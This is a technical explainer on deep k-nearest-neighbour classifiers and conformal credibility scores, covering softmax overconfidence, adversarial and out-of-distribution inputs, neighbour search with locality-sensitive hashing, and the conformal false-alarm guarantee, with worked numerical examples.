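# Deep k-nearest-neighbour classification with conformal credibility scores

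## Why compare a network's prediction with its training data

A deep k-nearest-neighbour classifier (DkNN) makes predictions using a neural network that has already been trained. For each new input, it finds the training examples that the network processes most similarly and predicts the label they support best. It also gives the prediction a credibility score, which should be low when the training data offer little support for any label. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) introduced the method in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* with security in mind. They wanted a classifier whose predictions on unfamiliar or manipulated inputs would come with a warning.

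### Layers and neighbours

A classifier network sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for instance photographs of road signs into types of sign. It consists of layers, which are functions that act one after another. A network with three layers computes

f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x)))

where x is the input (for an image, the list of its pixel values). A typical layer takes the numbers that the previous layer put out, forms weighted sums of them and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The result is a vector of numbers called activations, and this vector is the layer's representation of the input. In an image network the early representations tend to reflect shapes and colours, and later ones parts of objects. The last layer gives one score per class. Representations can be large: in the networks that Papernot and McDaniel tested, the first layers put out tens of thousands of activations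 per image.

The training algorithm repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures the error of the final output and adjusts all the weights to reduce it. The usual measure of error has no term for the intermediate representations, but the last step of the network is a simple linear rule, which can separate the classes only if the earlier layers have already moved them apart. So by the late layers, examples with the same label tend to lie close together.

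The k-nearest-neighbour rule, which Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges developed in 1951, classifies a new point by finding the k labelled examples nearest to it and taking the most frequent label among them. It needs no training beyond storing the labelled examples.

A k-nearest-neighbour rule can classify a fruit as a lemon or an orange by its width and height in centimetres. Suppose the stored lemons measure 5 by 8, 6 by 8 and 6 by 9, and the stored oranges 7 by 7, 8 by 7 and 8 by 8. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours of a new fruit measuring 6 by 7 are the 6-by-8 lemon and the 7-by-7 orange, each at distance 1, and the 5-by-8 lemon at distance 1.4. The rule classifies the fruit as a lemon by two votes to one, and the split vote suggests that the case is close. A watermelon measuring 25 by 30 is classified as an orange, also by two votes to one, even though its three nearest neighbours are all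 about 28 cm away. The vote does not take into account how far away the neighbours are.

The nearest-neighbour rule works less well on raw pixels than on fruit. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can put it far from the original, and in spaces with very many dimensions, most points are nearly the same distance from one another. Each layer of a trained network provides a better space in which to search for neighbours.

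### Softmax confidence and its failures

Most classifier networks already come with a number that looks like a measure of certainty. The scores that the last layer gives to the classes, known as logits, can take any value. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax(z)ⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

Softmax converts logits of 5, 2 and 1 to roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest value is the softmax confidence, which people commonly read as the probability that the prediction is right.

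There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, softmax confidence is relative, because the formula divides a total of 1 among the known classes and leaves no probability for "none of these". Second, it depends on the size of the logits, so doubling the three logits above to 10, 4 and 2 raises the softmax confidence from 0.94 to 0.997, although the order of the classes stays the same.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a mild condition on the weights, scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's softmax confidence towards 1. A ReLU network uses a non-linear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function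 of the input plus a constant. Because there are only finitely many regions, an input multiplied by a growing factor α eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes with α at its own fixed rate, so the lead of the class with the highest rate grows without limit and the softmax confidence tends to 1. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, does not prevent this.

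Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but experiments in the same paper also found high confidence on images unlike the training data. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average softmax confidence of 99% on digits and 82% on handwritten letters, although it had no classes for letters. A network trained on photographed house numbers averaged 73% on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise and then forced it back into the valid range of pixel values, each of the four ordinarily trained networks gave more than 98% of the resulting images a softmax confidence above 95%.

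Newer and better networks have not made softmax confidence more informative. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting models from being copied, reports a median softmax confidence above 0.99999 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, and attributes such values to the quality of the model rather than to the number of classes. When nearly every input scores close to 1, it is hard to tell good predictions from bad by their scores. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, by Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), gives an example in which a network classified one image correctly with a softmax confidence of 1.0, but ranked the true class of another 27th out of 100 with a softmax confidence of 0.998.

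In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem lies in the features a classifier learns. A network that learned only to separate cats from dogs need not represent what makes an aeroplane different from both. If the aeroplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, the network will assign it to one of those classes with high softmax confidence. Across 14 image networks, they set the threshold on softmax confidence and similar scores so that 95% of in-distribution images passed. On average, more than 60% of out-of-distribution images also passed.

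A radial basis function network, an older design, scores an input by its closeness to stored training points. Hein and colleagues also proved that, by contrast, this network's class probabilities even out as the input moves away from those points. This is one reason to use the training data again when making a prediction.

### Adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. In symbols, the attacker starts from an input x that the network classifies correctly and looks for a perturbation δ such that

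f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker is allowed. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance.

The choice of norm determines which changes to an image count as small. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 in both norms. A limit of 0.1 in L∞ therefore allows only the first change, while a limit of 1 in L2 allows only the second. Both norms are proxies for what researchers care about, which is whether a person would still give the image its original label.

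Softmax confidence is least reliable on adversarial examples, where the four ordinary networks of Hein and colleagues each had an average confidence of at least 99.9%. One of them, which classified objects into 100 classes, averaged only 75% on ordinary test images, so a threshold on its softmax confidence would have rejected real images more readily than manipulated ones.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source than the training data. Researchers usually distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift. In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the network has no label for, such as a letter given to a digit classifier. In covariate shift, the label still applies but the appearance has changed, as when a digit is rotated by 45 degrees. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of how such data relates to adversarial examples,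 place adversarial examples under covariate shift, at the end closest to ordinary data.

The difference affects what a defence should do. An adversarial example is close to an ordinary input, and its correct label is one the network can give, so a defence can succeed by recovering that label or by rejecting the input. The letter has no correct label for the network to recover, so rejection is the only good outcome. It may also have been submitted without any intent to cause harm. The two categories overlap, since an attacker can also perturb a foreign input until a detector accepts it as ordinary, as Karunanayake and colleagues point out.

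### The argument of 2018

Papernot and McDaniel proposed a single check for both kinds of input. They reasoned from what must happen inside a network when it makes a mistake. Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a panda so that the network labels it a school bus. The picture still resembles other pandas at the input, but its representation lies with the school buses at the output. At least one layer in between must have turned a representation close to the right class into one closer to the wrong class.

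The labels of the nearest training examples should show where this happens. If we run the altered panda through the network and find the training images with the closest representations at each layer, most should be pandas in the early layers and school buses in the late ones. For an unaltered panda, the neighbours should be pandas at nearly every layer. A change of labels between early and late layers is a warning that the final answer lacks support from the training data, even when its softmax confidence is close to 1.

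The change should be gradual because an adversarial perturbation starts small and grows as each layer magnifies it. Papernot and Frosst demonstrate this interactively with a three-layer network in *How to know when machine learning does not know*. As the reader strengthens the perturbation, the input moves towards training points of a wrong class first at the output layer, then at the second layer, and finally at the first.

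The argument depends on Papernot and McDaniel's premise that the input is in the correct class "by definition" before the first layer acts on it. But an input can belong to a class without lying near its other members. A carelessly written 4 may lie among the 9s from the beginning, so its neighbours may agree on the wrong label at every layer without any layer having moved it. The premise is safer for adversarial examples, because the attacker started with an input that the network classified correctly and could change it only slightly. Even then, an attacker who knows about the check can also target the early layers, and Papernot and McDaniel tested this kind of attack.

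The argument does not apply to a foreign input, because such an input has no true class. Its neighbours may often have mixed labels, or different labels at different layers, but nothing guarantees this. As the example of the watermelon among the lemons and oranges shows, neighbours can agree on a label even when they are all far from the input.

Representations can also be close for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The dogs' representations overlapped heavily with the cats', and a detector based on distance between representations scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A neighbour search in that layer would presumably return neighbours that agree on the label "cat". The DkNN also uses earlier layers, where dogs and cats might still differ, but whether that helps would need to be tested.

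### What the neighbours were meant to provide

The 2018 paper proposed using the same list of neighbours to make deep learning "confident, interpretable and robust", the three goals in its full title.

The first aim was to better estimate how far to rely on a prediction. Bayesian methods, which replace the single set of weights with a probability distribution over many, are also meant to do this, but Papernot and McDaniel judged that they require too much computation for large networks. They instead counted neighbours with the wrong label, which requires only the existing network. They then converted the count into a credibility score using conformal prediction, a statistical procedure that compares the count with those for labelled examples kept out of training.

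Papernot and McDaniel hoped the DkNN would be robust because it uses every layer. An attacker who only has to change a network's final output can make a tiny perturbation and let the network magnify it. To get past the DkNN with a high credibility score, the attacker also has to bring the input close to training examples of the wrong class in the early layers, which they expected to require changes large enough to alter what the image shows.

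The neighbours can help explain a prediction because they are training examples that a person can look at. Papernot and Frosst give the example of a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a machine-learning system. Seeing which past patients' records the diagnosis is based on would help the doctor avoid trusting it blindly or dismissing it outright.

*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) traces this last idea to 1999, when two groups arrived at it separately. A group in South Korea used a network to work out how much each input feature mattered, then used those weights to retrieve similar past cases. In the United States, Rich Caruana and colleagues had a network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. To explain a prediction for a new patient, they presented the training patients whose hidden-layer activations were closest to the new patient's by Euclidean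 distance.

Papernot and McDaniel, who credit Caruana's group with pioneering the approach, extended it from a single hidden layer to all layers. In their DkNN, the labels of the retrieved cases determine the prediction, whereas older systems used the cases to explain a prediction made by the network. When the DkNN appeared, there was little evidence that similar cases help people understand a model. Keane and Kenny screened 1,102 search results and found fewer than five papers with adequate user tests.

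### What stays and what changes

The DkNN takes a network trained with any standard algorithm and does not change its weights. Papernot and Frosst explicitly do not claim to have made the network itself robust, since it is "in fact unchanged". If a layer represents two kinds of input in the same way, a neighbour search in that layer cannot tell them apart.

An ordinary classifier picks the class with the largest logit and reports the softmax confidence. The DkNN replaces this last step by finding the k training examples nearest to the input in each layer's representation and choosing a label based on theirs. The two predictions can differ, and according to Papernot and Frosst this typically happens when the network's own prediction was wrong or uncertain. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the DkNN still needs the training data after training ends. It has to keep the examples' labels and their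 representations at every layer, and search them each time it makes a prediction.

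## How neighbour labels become a prediction and a credibility score

The DkNN pools the labels of an input's neighbours from all layers and normally predicts the most frequent one. It then computes a credibility score by comparing the support for this label with the support that labelled examples from outside the training set get for their true labels.

### Storing the representations

*Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018), which adapts the DkNN to text, describes how the method runs every training example through the trained network and saves each layer's output.

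The networks that Papernot and McDaniel tested consist mostly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations. To compare two images at such a layer, a program first writes out all the grids as one long vector.

The DkNN measures how close two of these vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

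cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1, because they point in the same direction and the formula cancels out their lengths. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), who rebuilt the DkNN to attack it in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that cosine similarity gives the same neighbours as Euclidean distance if every vector is first scaled to length 1. This is because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v) for vectors of that length. The *DkNN* in the Python library scio instead uses Euclidean distance by default.

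Papernot and McDaniel tested the method on three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs of 43 types). They chose k = 75 after trying a grid of settings. The MNIST and SVHN networks have four layers, so each input has 300 neighbours, and the GTSRB network has five, so each input has 375. A training image that is close to the input at several layers is counted once for each of them.

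The MNIST network illustrates the memory required. Its input images are 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer has 64 filters and moves each two pixels at a time, which produces 64 grids of 14 by 14 activations. The table covers the remaining layers for a training set of 60,000 images, at four bytes per number.

| Layer | Output | Numbers per image | Memory for 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 14 × 14 × 64 | 12,544 | 3,011 MB |
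| Second convolution | 5 × 5 × 128 | 3,200 | 768 MB |
| Third convolution | 1 × 1 × 128 | 128 | 31 MB |
| Class scores | 10 | 10 | 2 MB |
| Total | | 15,882 | about 3.8 GB |

The images take up 47 MB at one byte per pixel, so the stored representations are about 80 times as large. The first layer accounts for nearly four fifths of the memory but supplies only a quarter of the neighbours.

Comparing each new input with every stored vector is also slow. It takes 15,882 × 60,000 multiplications, or about 950 million. Running the image through the network takes only about 8.6 million, so a prediction with a full search would need more than a hundred times as much computation as the network alone.

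The storage needed for activations grows quickly with the size of the images and of the training set. The first layer of a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, outputs 112 × 112 × 64 activations per image. Storing these for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images would take about 4 terabytes. When Papernot and McDaniel used a ResNet to show how neighbours can explain a prediction, they searched only its last hidden layer.

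One solution is to shorten the vectors. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) describes a related system by Dubey and colleagues that averages each filter's grid to a single number, joins the results from all layers, and then reduces the number of dimensions with principal component analysis. In the MNIST network, the averaging alone would cut 15,882 numbers per image to 330, and the total to about 79 MB, but it would also discard all information about where in the image a filter responded. In *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) also reduce the number of dimensions before they search for neighbours.

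*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) raises the question of whether the DkNN can cope with large datasets, and cites Dubey and colleagues' system, which handles more than a billion images, as evidence that neighbour search can. That system takes a weighted average of the neighbours' softmax outputs instead of counting their labels, so its success shows that the search is feasible at this scale, but not that the DkNN's scores would work well there.

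### Finding neighbours without searching everything

Papernot and McDaniel avoid the full search with locality-sensitive hashing. A hash function assigns every vector to one of a limited number of buckets, and a locality-sensitive one is more likely to put two vectors in the same bucket if they are close together. The program can then compare a new input only with the stored vectors in its bucket.

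The DkNN uses the hashing method from *Practical and Optimal LSH for Angular Distance* (Andoni, Indyk and colleagues, 2015). The paper defines locality sensitivity with two distances and two probabilities. Vectors no more than r₁ apart must share a bucket with probability at least p₁, and vectors at least r₂ apart must share one with probability at most p₂. The larger p₁ is relative to p₂, the better the hash function separates near vectors from far ones.

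Their hash function is the cross-polytope hash. As *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) explains, it rotates the input vector at random and returns the closest coordinate axis, together with its sign. In practice, this means finding the coordinate with the largest absolute value. Suppose that three vectors of roughly length 1 look like this after the rotation:

- (0.2, −0.9, 0.4)
- (0.3, −0.8, 0.5)
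- (0.9, 0.1, −0.4)

The first two go into the bucket for the negative second axis, and the last into the bucket for the positive first axis. In d dimensions there are 2d buckets.

Andoni and colleagues proved how fast the chance of sharing a bucket falls with distance. For two vectors of length 1 that are τ apart, and leaving out a lower-order factor,

Pr[same bucket] ≈ d^(−τ²/(4 − τ²)).

The exponent is −1/15 at a distance of 0.5, −1/3 at a distance of 1, and −1 at a distance of √2, where the vectors are at right angles. In many dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly at right angles, so most stored vectors rarely share a bucket with the input.

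A single rotation may still put a bucket boundary between two close vectors, so the program keeps several tables of buckets, each with its own rotation. It collects the stored vectors that share a bucket with the input in any table, computes their exact similarity to the input, and keeps the best k. Extra tables take up memory, so Andoni and colleagues also developed a version that also searches other buckets in each table, starting with those the input narrowly missed. For the vector (0.2, −0.9, 0.4), the next bucket is the one for the positive third axis.

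The rotation can also be slow, because multiplying a vector of d numbers by a random d × d matrix takes d² steps, or about 157 million for the first layer of the MNIST network. Andoni and colleagues instead used a sequence of random sign changes and fast transforms that takes time proportional to d log d, and d log₂ d is only about 171,000 for this layer. They had no proof that this works as well as a true random rotation, but it did in their experiments.

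On datasets of about 100,000 to 100 million points, their method was up to 700 times as fast as comparing the input with every point. Its advantage should grow with the amount of data. When "far" means twice as far as "near", the theoretical search time grows with the seventh root of the number of points (an exponent of 1/7), so ten times as much data would take 1.4 times as long to search. Real hash functions approach this rate slowly. According to Andoni and colleagues, even an exponent of 0.2 requires more than 100,000 buckets per hash function.

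Sitawarin and Wagner used this kind of hashing through FALCONN, a library that implements it for cosine similarity. The search is approximate, so it can miss true nearest neighbours. This should do little harm to a DkNN, because the example that replaces a missed neighbour will often have the same label. The calibration examples go through the same search, so any misses affect both the test input's score and the calibration scores it is later compared with.

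### Counting the neighbours that disagree

Once the DkNN has the neighbours, it uses only their labels. Write Ω_λ(x) for the list of labels of the k neighbours of input x at layer λ, with repetitions. The nonconformity score of x with a candidate label j is the number of neighbours, over all l layers, that have some other label:

α(x, j) = Σ_λ |{i ∈ Ω_λ(x) : i ≠ j}|

The score runs from 0, when every neighbour has the label j, to lk, when none does. The DkNN computes it for every label, because any of them could still be the prediction.

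For example, a DkNN with three layers, k = 5 and three classes, A, B and C, finds 15 neighbours for each input. If a clean input has 13 neighbours labelled A, one labelled B and one labelled C, its nonconformity is 2 for A and 14 for both B and C.

Now suppose that an attacker has altered another input from class A so that the network classifies it as B. Its neighbours change from layer to layer:

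| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at layer 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbours at layer 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Neighbours at layer 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Neighbours at all layers | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Nonconformity | 9 | 6 | 15 |

Real attacks produce a similar pattern. Sitawarin and Wagner show the five nearest neighbours of a handwritten 6 at each of four layers, and all 20 are 6s. After they altered the image so that the DkNN classified it as a 5, most of its neighbours were 5s. The first-layer neighbours were generally still 6s, but nearly all the last-layer neighbours were 5s.

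### Comparing the count with a calibration set

The attacked input has a nonconformity of 6 for its best label. Whether 6 is high depends on the task, since even ordinary inputs may have neighbours with mixed labels if the classes look alike. The DkNN therefore needs a set of typical scores for comparison.

These come from the calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the network did not see in training. For each calibration example, the DkNN finds the neighbours and computes the nonconformity of the true label. It does this once and keeps the scores. Suppose that the small DkNN has 20 calibration examples with these scores:

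0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 10

Eight of the examples share their label with all 15 of their neighbours. The example with a score of 10 shares its label with only five. It may be an unusual member of its class, or its label may be wrong.

The conformal p-value of label j for a new input x is the share of the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new one:

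p_j(x) = |{α ∈ A : α ≥ α(x, j)}| / |A|

Here A is the list of calibration scores and |A| is its length. A small p-value means that few calibration examples fit their true labels as badly as x fits j.

The clean input has a nonconformity of 2 for label A. Eight of the 20 calibration scores are 2 or higher, so A's p-value is 8/20 = 0.40. No calibration score reaches 14, so B and C both have a p-value of 0. For the attacked input, two calibration scores are at least 6, which gives B a p-value of 2/20 = 0.10. One is at least 9, which gives A a p-value of 0.05. C has a p-value of 0.

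The DkNN then predicts the label with the largest p-value. The prediction's credibility is that p-value, and its conformal confidence is one minus the second-largest p-value.

| | p-value of A | p-value of B | p-value of C | Prediction | Credibility | Conformal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Attacked input | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | B | 0.10 | 0.95 |

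The attack changed the prediction, but the credibility of 0.10 gives the user a reason to distrust it. A system with a threshold such as 0.15 would reject the input. It would also reject some ordinary inputs. The calibration examples with scores of 7 and 10 would have credibility below 0.15 if they arrived as new inputs and the DkNN gave them their true labels.

The DkNN uses the inductive variant of conformal prediction, which trains the network once and compares new inputs with a calibration set of examples held out from training. The original form adds the new input to the training data with each candidate label in turn and recomputes the scores each time. With a neural network, this would mean retraining for every prediction.

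Papernot and McDaniel set aside 750 calibration examples from the test data for MNIST and SVHN, and 850 for GTSRB because it has more classes. Sitawarin and Wagner also used 750 for MNIST, 75 of each digit, which left 9,250 images for testing. A larger calibration set gives finer p-values, since 20 examples allow only steps of 0.05 while 750 allow steps of about 0.0013. But it also leaves fewer examples for training or testing.

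Two details of the formula affect the numbers. The first is the sign ≥, which Papernot and McDaniel use in their equation, although their text describes calibration scores "larger" than the new one. The choice between ≥ and > matters because ties are common, since nonconformity scores are whole numbers and many inputs score 0. An input whose neighbours all agree has a credibility of 1 with ≥, but a strict > would lower this to 12/20 = 0.60 in the small DkNN. The clean input's credibility would fall from 0.40 to 0.25.

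The other detail is whether the new input counts as one of the examples. *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2008) includes it, which adds 1 to the numerator and denominator. The credibility of the clean input would then be 9/21, or 0.43, and no p-value could be lower than 1/21. The DkNN leaves the new input out, so a label can have a p-value of exactly 0. With hundreds of calibration examples, the choice barely changes the p-values, but it has some effect on the statistical guarantee.

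### Why conformal confidence can be high when credibility is low

The attacked input has a conformal confidence of 0.95 and a credibility of 0.10. These values are compatible because conformal confidence measures how badly the second-best label fits, while credibility measures how well the predicted label fits. If every label fits badly, the prediction will have high conformal confidence and low credibility.

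Gammerman and Vovk describe the same recipe for turning p-values into a prediction and two scores, and give a real example from a collection of handwritten digits. They computed nonconformity with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, instead of neighbours. For one image of a 6, the p-values for the ten digits were between 0.32% and 1.43%. The largest belonged to 4, so the method wrongly predicted a 4, with a conformal confidence of 98.93% and a credibility of 1.43%. They think the image itself was strange, which made every label look unlikely. They expect the same result if someone shows a letter to a system trained on digits.

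In a DkNN, conformal confidence is even less informative than this suggests. The lk neighbours are divided among the labels, so the runner-up can have at most half of them, and its nonconformity is at least lk/2. In the small DkNN, it is at least 8, because scores are whole numbers. Only one calibration score in 20 is that high, so the runner-up's p-value is at most 0.05, and every input, however odd, has a conformal confidence of at least 0.95.

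By the same argument, the conformal confidence of any DkNN is at least one minus the share of calibration examples whose true label got half of the neighbours or fewer. That share is small when the network separates its classes well, which explains why Papernot and McDaniel found high conformal confidence on a large majority of inputs, while credibility varied. They concentrated on credibility in their experiments.

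Neither number is the probability that the prediction is right. Papernot and McDaniel describe the second-largest p-value as the probability that some label other than the predicted one is correct, but the formula does not support this. The p-value of 0.05 for label A means that one calibration example in 20 fitted its true label at least as badly as the attacked input fits A, which is in fact the correct label. The clean input's credibility of 0.40 means that, with 13 supporting neighbours out of 15, it ranks in the lower half of the calibration set for fit, not that the prediction has a 40% chance of being right.

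### The prediction is a pooled vote

A short derivation shows what the p-values add to the neighbour counts. Let N_j(x) be the number of neighbours with label j over all layers. Every one of the lk neighbours either has the label j or does not, so

α(x, j) = lk − N_j(x).

The label with the most neighbours has the lowest nonconformity. A lower nonconformity never reduces the p-value, because at least as many calibration scores will equal or exceed it. So, barring ties, the label with the most neighbours also has the largest p-value, and the DkNN's prediction is a plurality vote in which each layer casts k votes. The scio documentation likewise describes the standard DkNN as equivalent to counting the nearest neighbours in each class.

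The calibration set does not affect this vote. A user who needs only the predicted label could omit the set and count neighbours. The DkNN treats the network's class scores as one more layer in which to search for neighbours, so the network's own prediction does not decide the outcome. In the MNIST network, this layer supplies a quarter of the votes.

Because the DkNN counts neighbours from every layer, it can sometimes recover the right label when the network gets it wrong. Suppose a weaker attack leaves five A neighbours at the first layer of the small DkNN, four As and one B at the second, and five Bs at the third. The network would presumably predict B, since its last layer places the input among the Bs. The DkNN correctly predicts A, by nine votes to six, but the prediction's credibility is only 0.10, the same as for the attack that succeeded.

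The same substitution simplifies the definition of credibility. A calibration score is lk minus the number of neighbours that support the true label. It is at least as high as the new score when the calibration example has no more supporters than the new input. Write N*(x) for the number of neighbours that support the winning label, and N_c for the number that support the true label of calibration example c. Then

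credibility(x) = share of calibration examples with N_c ≤ N*(x).

Credibility is the winning label's vote count expressed as a rank. The rank puts the count on a scale from 0 to 1 that takes the difficulty of the task into account, but it adds no information about the input beyond the count itself. The full conversion for the small DkNN is as follows.

| Votes for the winner | Credibility |
|---|---|
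| 15 | 1.00 |
| 14 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.25 |
| 10 or 11 | 0.15 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.10 |
| 5, 6 or 7 | 0.05 |

A single dissenting neighbour lowers credibility sharply, from 1.00 to 0.60, because most ordinary inputs in this example have few or no dissenters. Credibility changes little once support is low, since only a few calibration examples have so little support. The table ends at 5 because the winner among three labels must have at least a third of the votes.

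Credibility depends only on how the scores rank inputs by strangeness, so a different way of counting that kept the same order would give the same credibility. The DkNN could use the proportion of disagreeing neighbours, for instance, or the square of their number. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007), by Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, makes this point about conformal prediction in general, with squaring a non-negative score as an example.

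Two labels tie when their nonconformity scores fall on the same flat part of the conversion to p-values. For example, an input with six votes for A, five for B and four for C has nonconformity scores of 9, 10 and 11. A and B both have a p-value of 0.05, because no calibration score separates 9 from 10. A program then has to break the tie another way, most sensibly by comparing the vote counts. Papernot and McDaniel report that identical p-values are uncommon in practice. When labels with different vote counts do tie, even the label with the most votes has little support, so the credibility is low whichever label the program chooses.

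### What the count leaves out

Adding up the votes discards which layer each one came from. The attacked input had four As and one B at the first layer, two As and three Bs at the second, and five Bs at the third, for totals of six As and nine Bs. An input with two As and three Bs at every layer has the same totals. So does one whose neighbours change in the opposite direction, from B at the first layer to A at the last. All three inputs receive the label B with a credibility of 0.10 and a conformal confidence of 0.95.

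This omission is surprising because Papernot and McDaniel justified the method on the grounds that an attacked input moves from the right class to the wrong one between the early and late layers. Such a move does lower the score, because votes for the original class reduce the winner's total. But an input that is ambiguous in every layer lowers the score in the same way. To tell the two cases apart, a user must look at the neighbours layer by layer.

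Every layer also has the same number of votes, however well it separates the classes. If the neighbours at the first layer have mixed labels for nearly all inputs, they add noise to the total and little information about the particular input. The calibration scores contain the same noise, so credibility is not low for all inputs, but a real anomaly at another layer becomes harder to detect. The scio library has an option, off by default, to score each layer separately and then combine the results. Later detection methods develop this idea much further.

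Another option in scio, also off by default, compares an input only with calibration examples of the candidate class. The standard DkNN uses a single list of calibration scores for all classes. If 8s usually have neighbours with more mixed labels than 1s do, an ordinary 8 will tend to have lower credibility than an ordinary 1. Rare classes have a further disadvantage. If a class has only 50 training examples and each layer uses 75 neighbours, at least 25 neighbours at each layer will belong to other classes, however typical the input is.

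The count also leaves out distance, as any k-nearest-neighbour vote does. Cosine similarity discards length as well, so a representation ten times as long as any in the training data has the same neighbours as a shorter one that points in the same direction.

In the earlier example of lemons and oranges, with k = 3 and ordinary distance, an object 30 cm wide and 10 cm high has all three oranges as its nearest neighbours, even though they are 22 to 23 cm away. Its nonconformity for the label "orange" is therefore 0, the best possible score, and its credibility would be 1.

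Older nonconformity scores did use distance. In their tutorial, Shafer and Vovk suggest dividing the distance to the nearest example with the candidate label by the distance to the nearest example with any other label. For a new fruit measuring 9 by 8 cm, the nearest orange is 1 cm away and the nearest lemon 3 cm, so the score for "orange" is 0.33. For the object of 30 by 10 cm, the distances are 22.1 and 24.0 cm, so the score is 0.92. The higher score means that the object fits the label "orange" much less well than the fruit does.

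The ratio approaches 1 as an input gets farther from the data, because the distances to the nearest orange and the nearest lemon cannot differ by more than the distance between those two fruits. A distant input is therefore scored as ambiguous. The DkNN's count does not have this tendency, which matters most for out-of-distribution inputs.

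## What the conformal guarantee covers

The conformal step gives the DkNN one mathematical guarantee. If a system rejects every input whose credibility is at most ε, it will on average reject at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, apart from a small correction. The guarantee holds for any network and does not depend on a large calibration set. It limits only false alarms, so experiments are needed to measure what share of adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs the system catches.

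### Where credibility comes from

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). Glenn Shafer coined the term "conformal predictor" in 2003.

Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk (1999), in *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility*, defined credibility and proposed using it to filter predictions. Someone for whom mistakes have serious consequences could reject predictions with low credibility, and raise the threshold as the consequences get worse. They trained a support vector machine on 500 handwritten digits to separate 8s from all other digits, and tested it on 100 more. It got three wrong, all of them 8s. Those three predictions had credibility of 4.6%, 4.5% and 0.8%, although their conformal confidence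 was at least 95%. The paper does not give the credibility of the 97 correct predictions, so the test does not show how many of those a filter would also have rejected.

In 2002, Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues introduced the inductive version of conformal prediction that the DkNN uses, which avoids retraining for every new input, in *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression*. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits their paper with the first description of what researchers now usually call split conformal prediction. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the method on Boston house prices with 99 calibration examples. The predicted ranges were meant to contain the true price at least 90% of the time, and they did so in 93.6% to 97.7% of cases, depending on the type of model.

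### Why false alarms are limited

The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, and so are the members of a fixed collection after a random shuffle. Randomly splitting a test set into calibration examples and new inputs therefore satisfies the assumption, however the test set was produced.

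Training examples cannot replace the calibration set. The network has already fitted their labels, and in a DkNN each would also be its own nearest neighbour at every layer. Their nonconformity scores would be lower than those of new inputs, which would look strange by comparison.

Let α₁, …, αₙ be the scores of the n calibration examples with their true labels, and αₙ₊₁ the score of the new input with its true label y. The usual conformal p-value counts the new input among the examples:

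p_y = |{i ≤ n + 1 : αᵢ ≥ αₙ₊₁}| / (n + 1)

Papadopoulos and colleagues prove its validity by imagining that chance first picks the n + 1 examples and only then their order.

1. Take the n + 1 scores without their order. Call a score extreme if at most ε(n + 1) of the scores, including itself, are at least as high. There can be at most ε(n + 1) extreme scores, because all of them are at least as high as the lowest extreme one.
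2. Now shuffle the examples. By exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to end up as the new input. The chance that the new input has an extreme score is therefore at most ε(n + 1)/(n + 1), which is ε.

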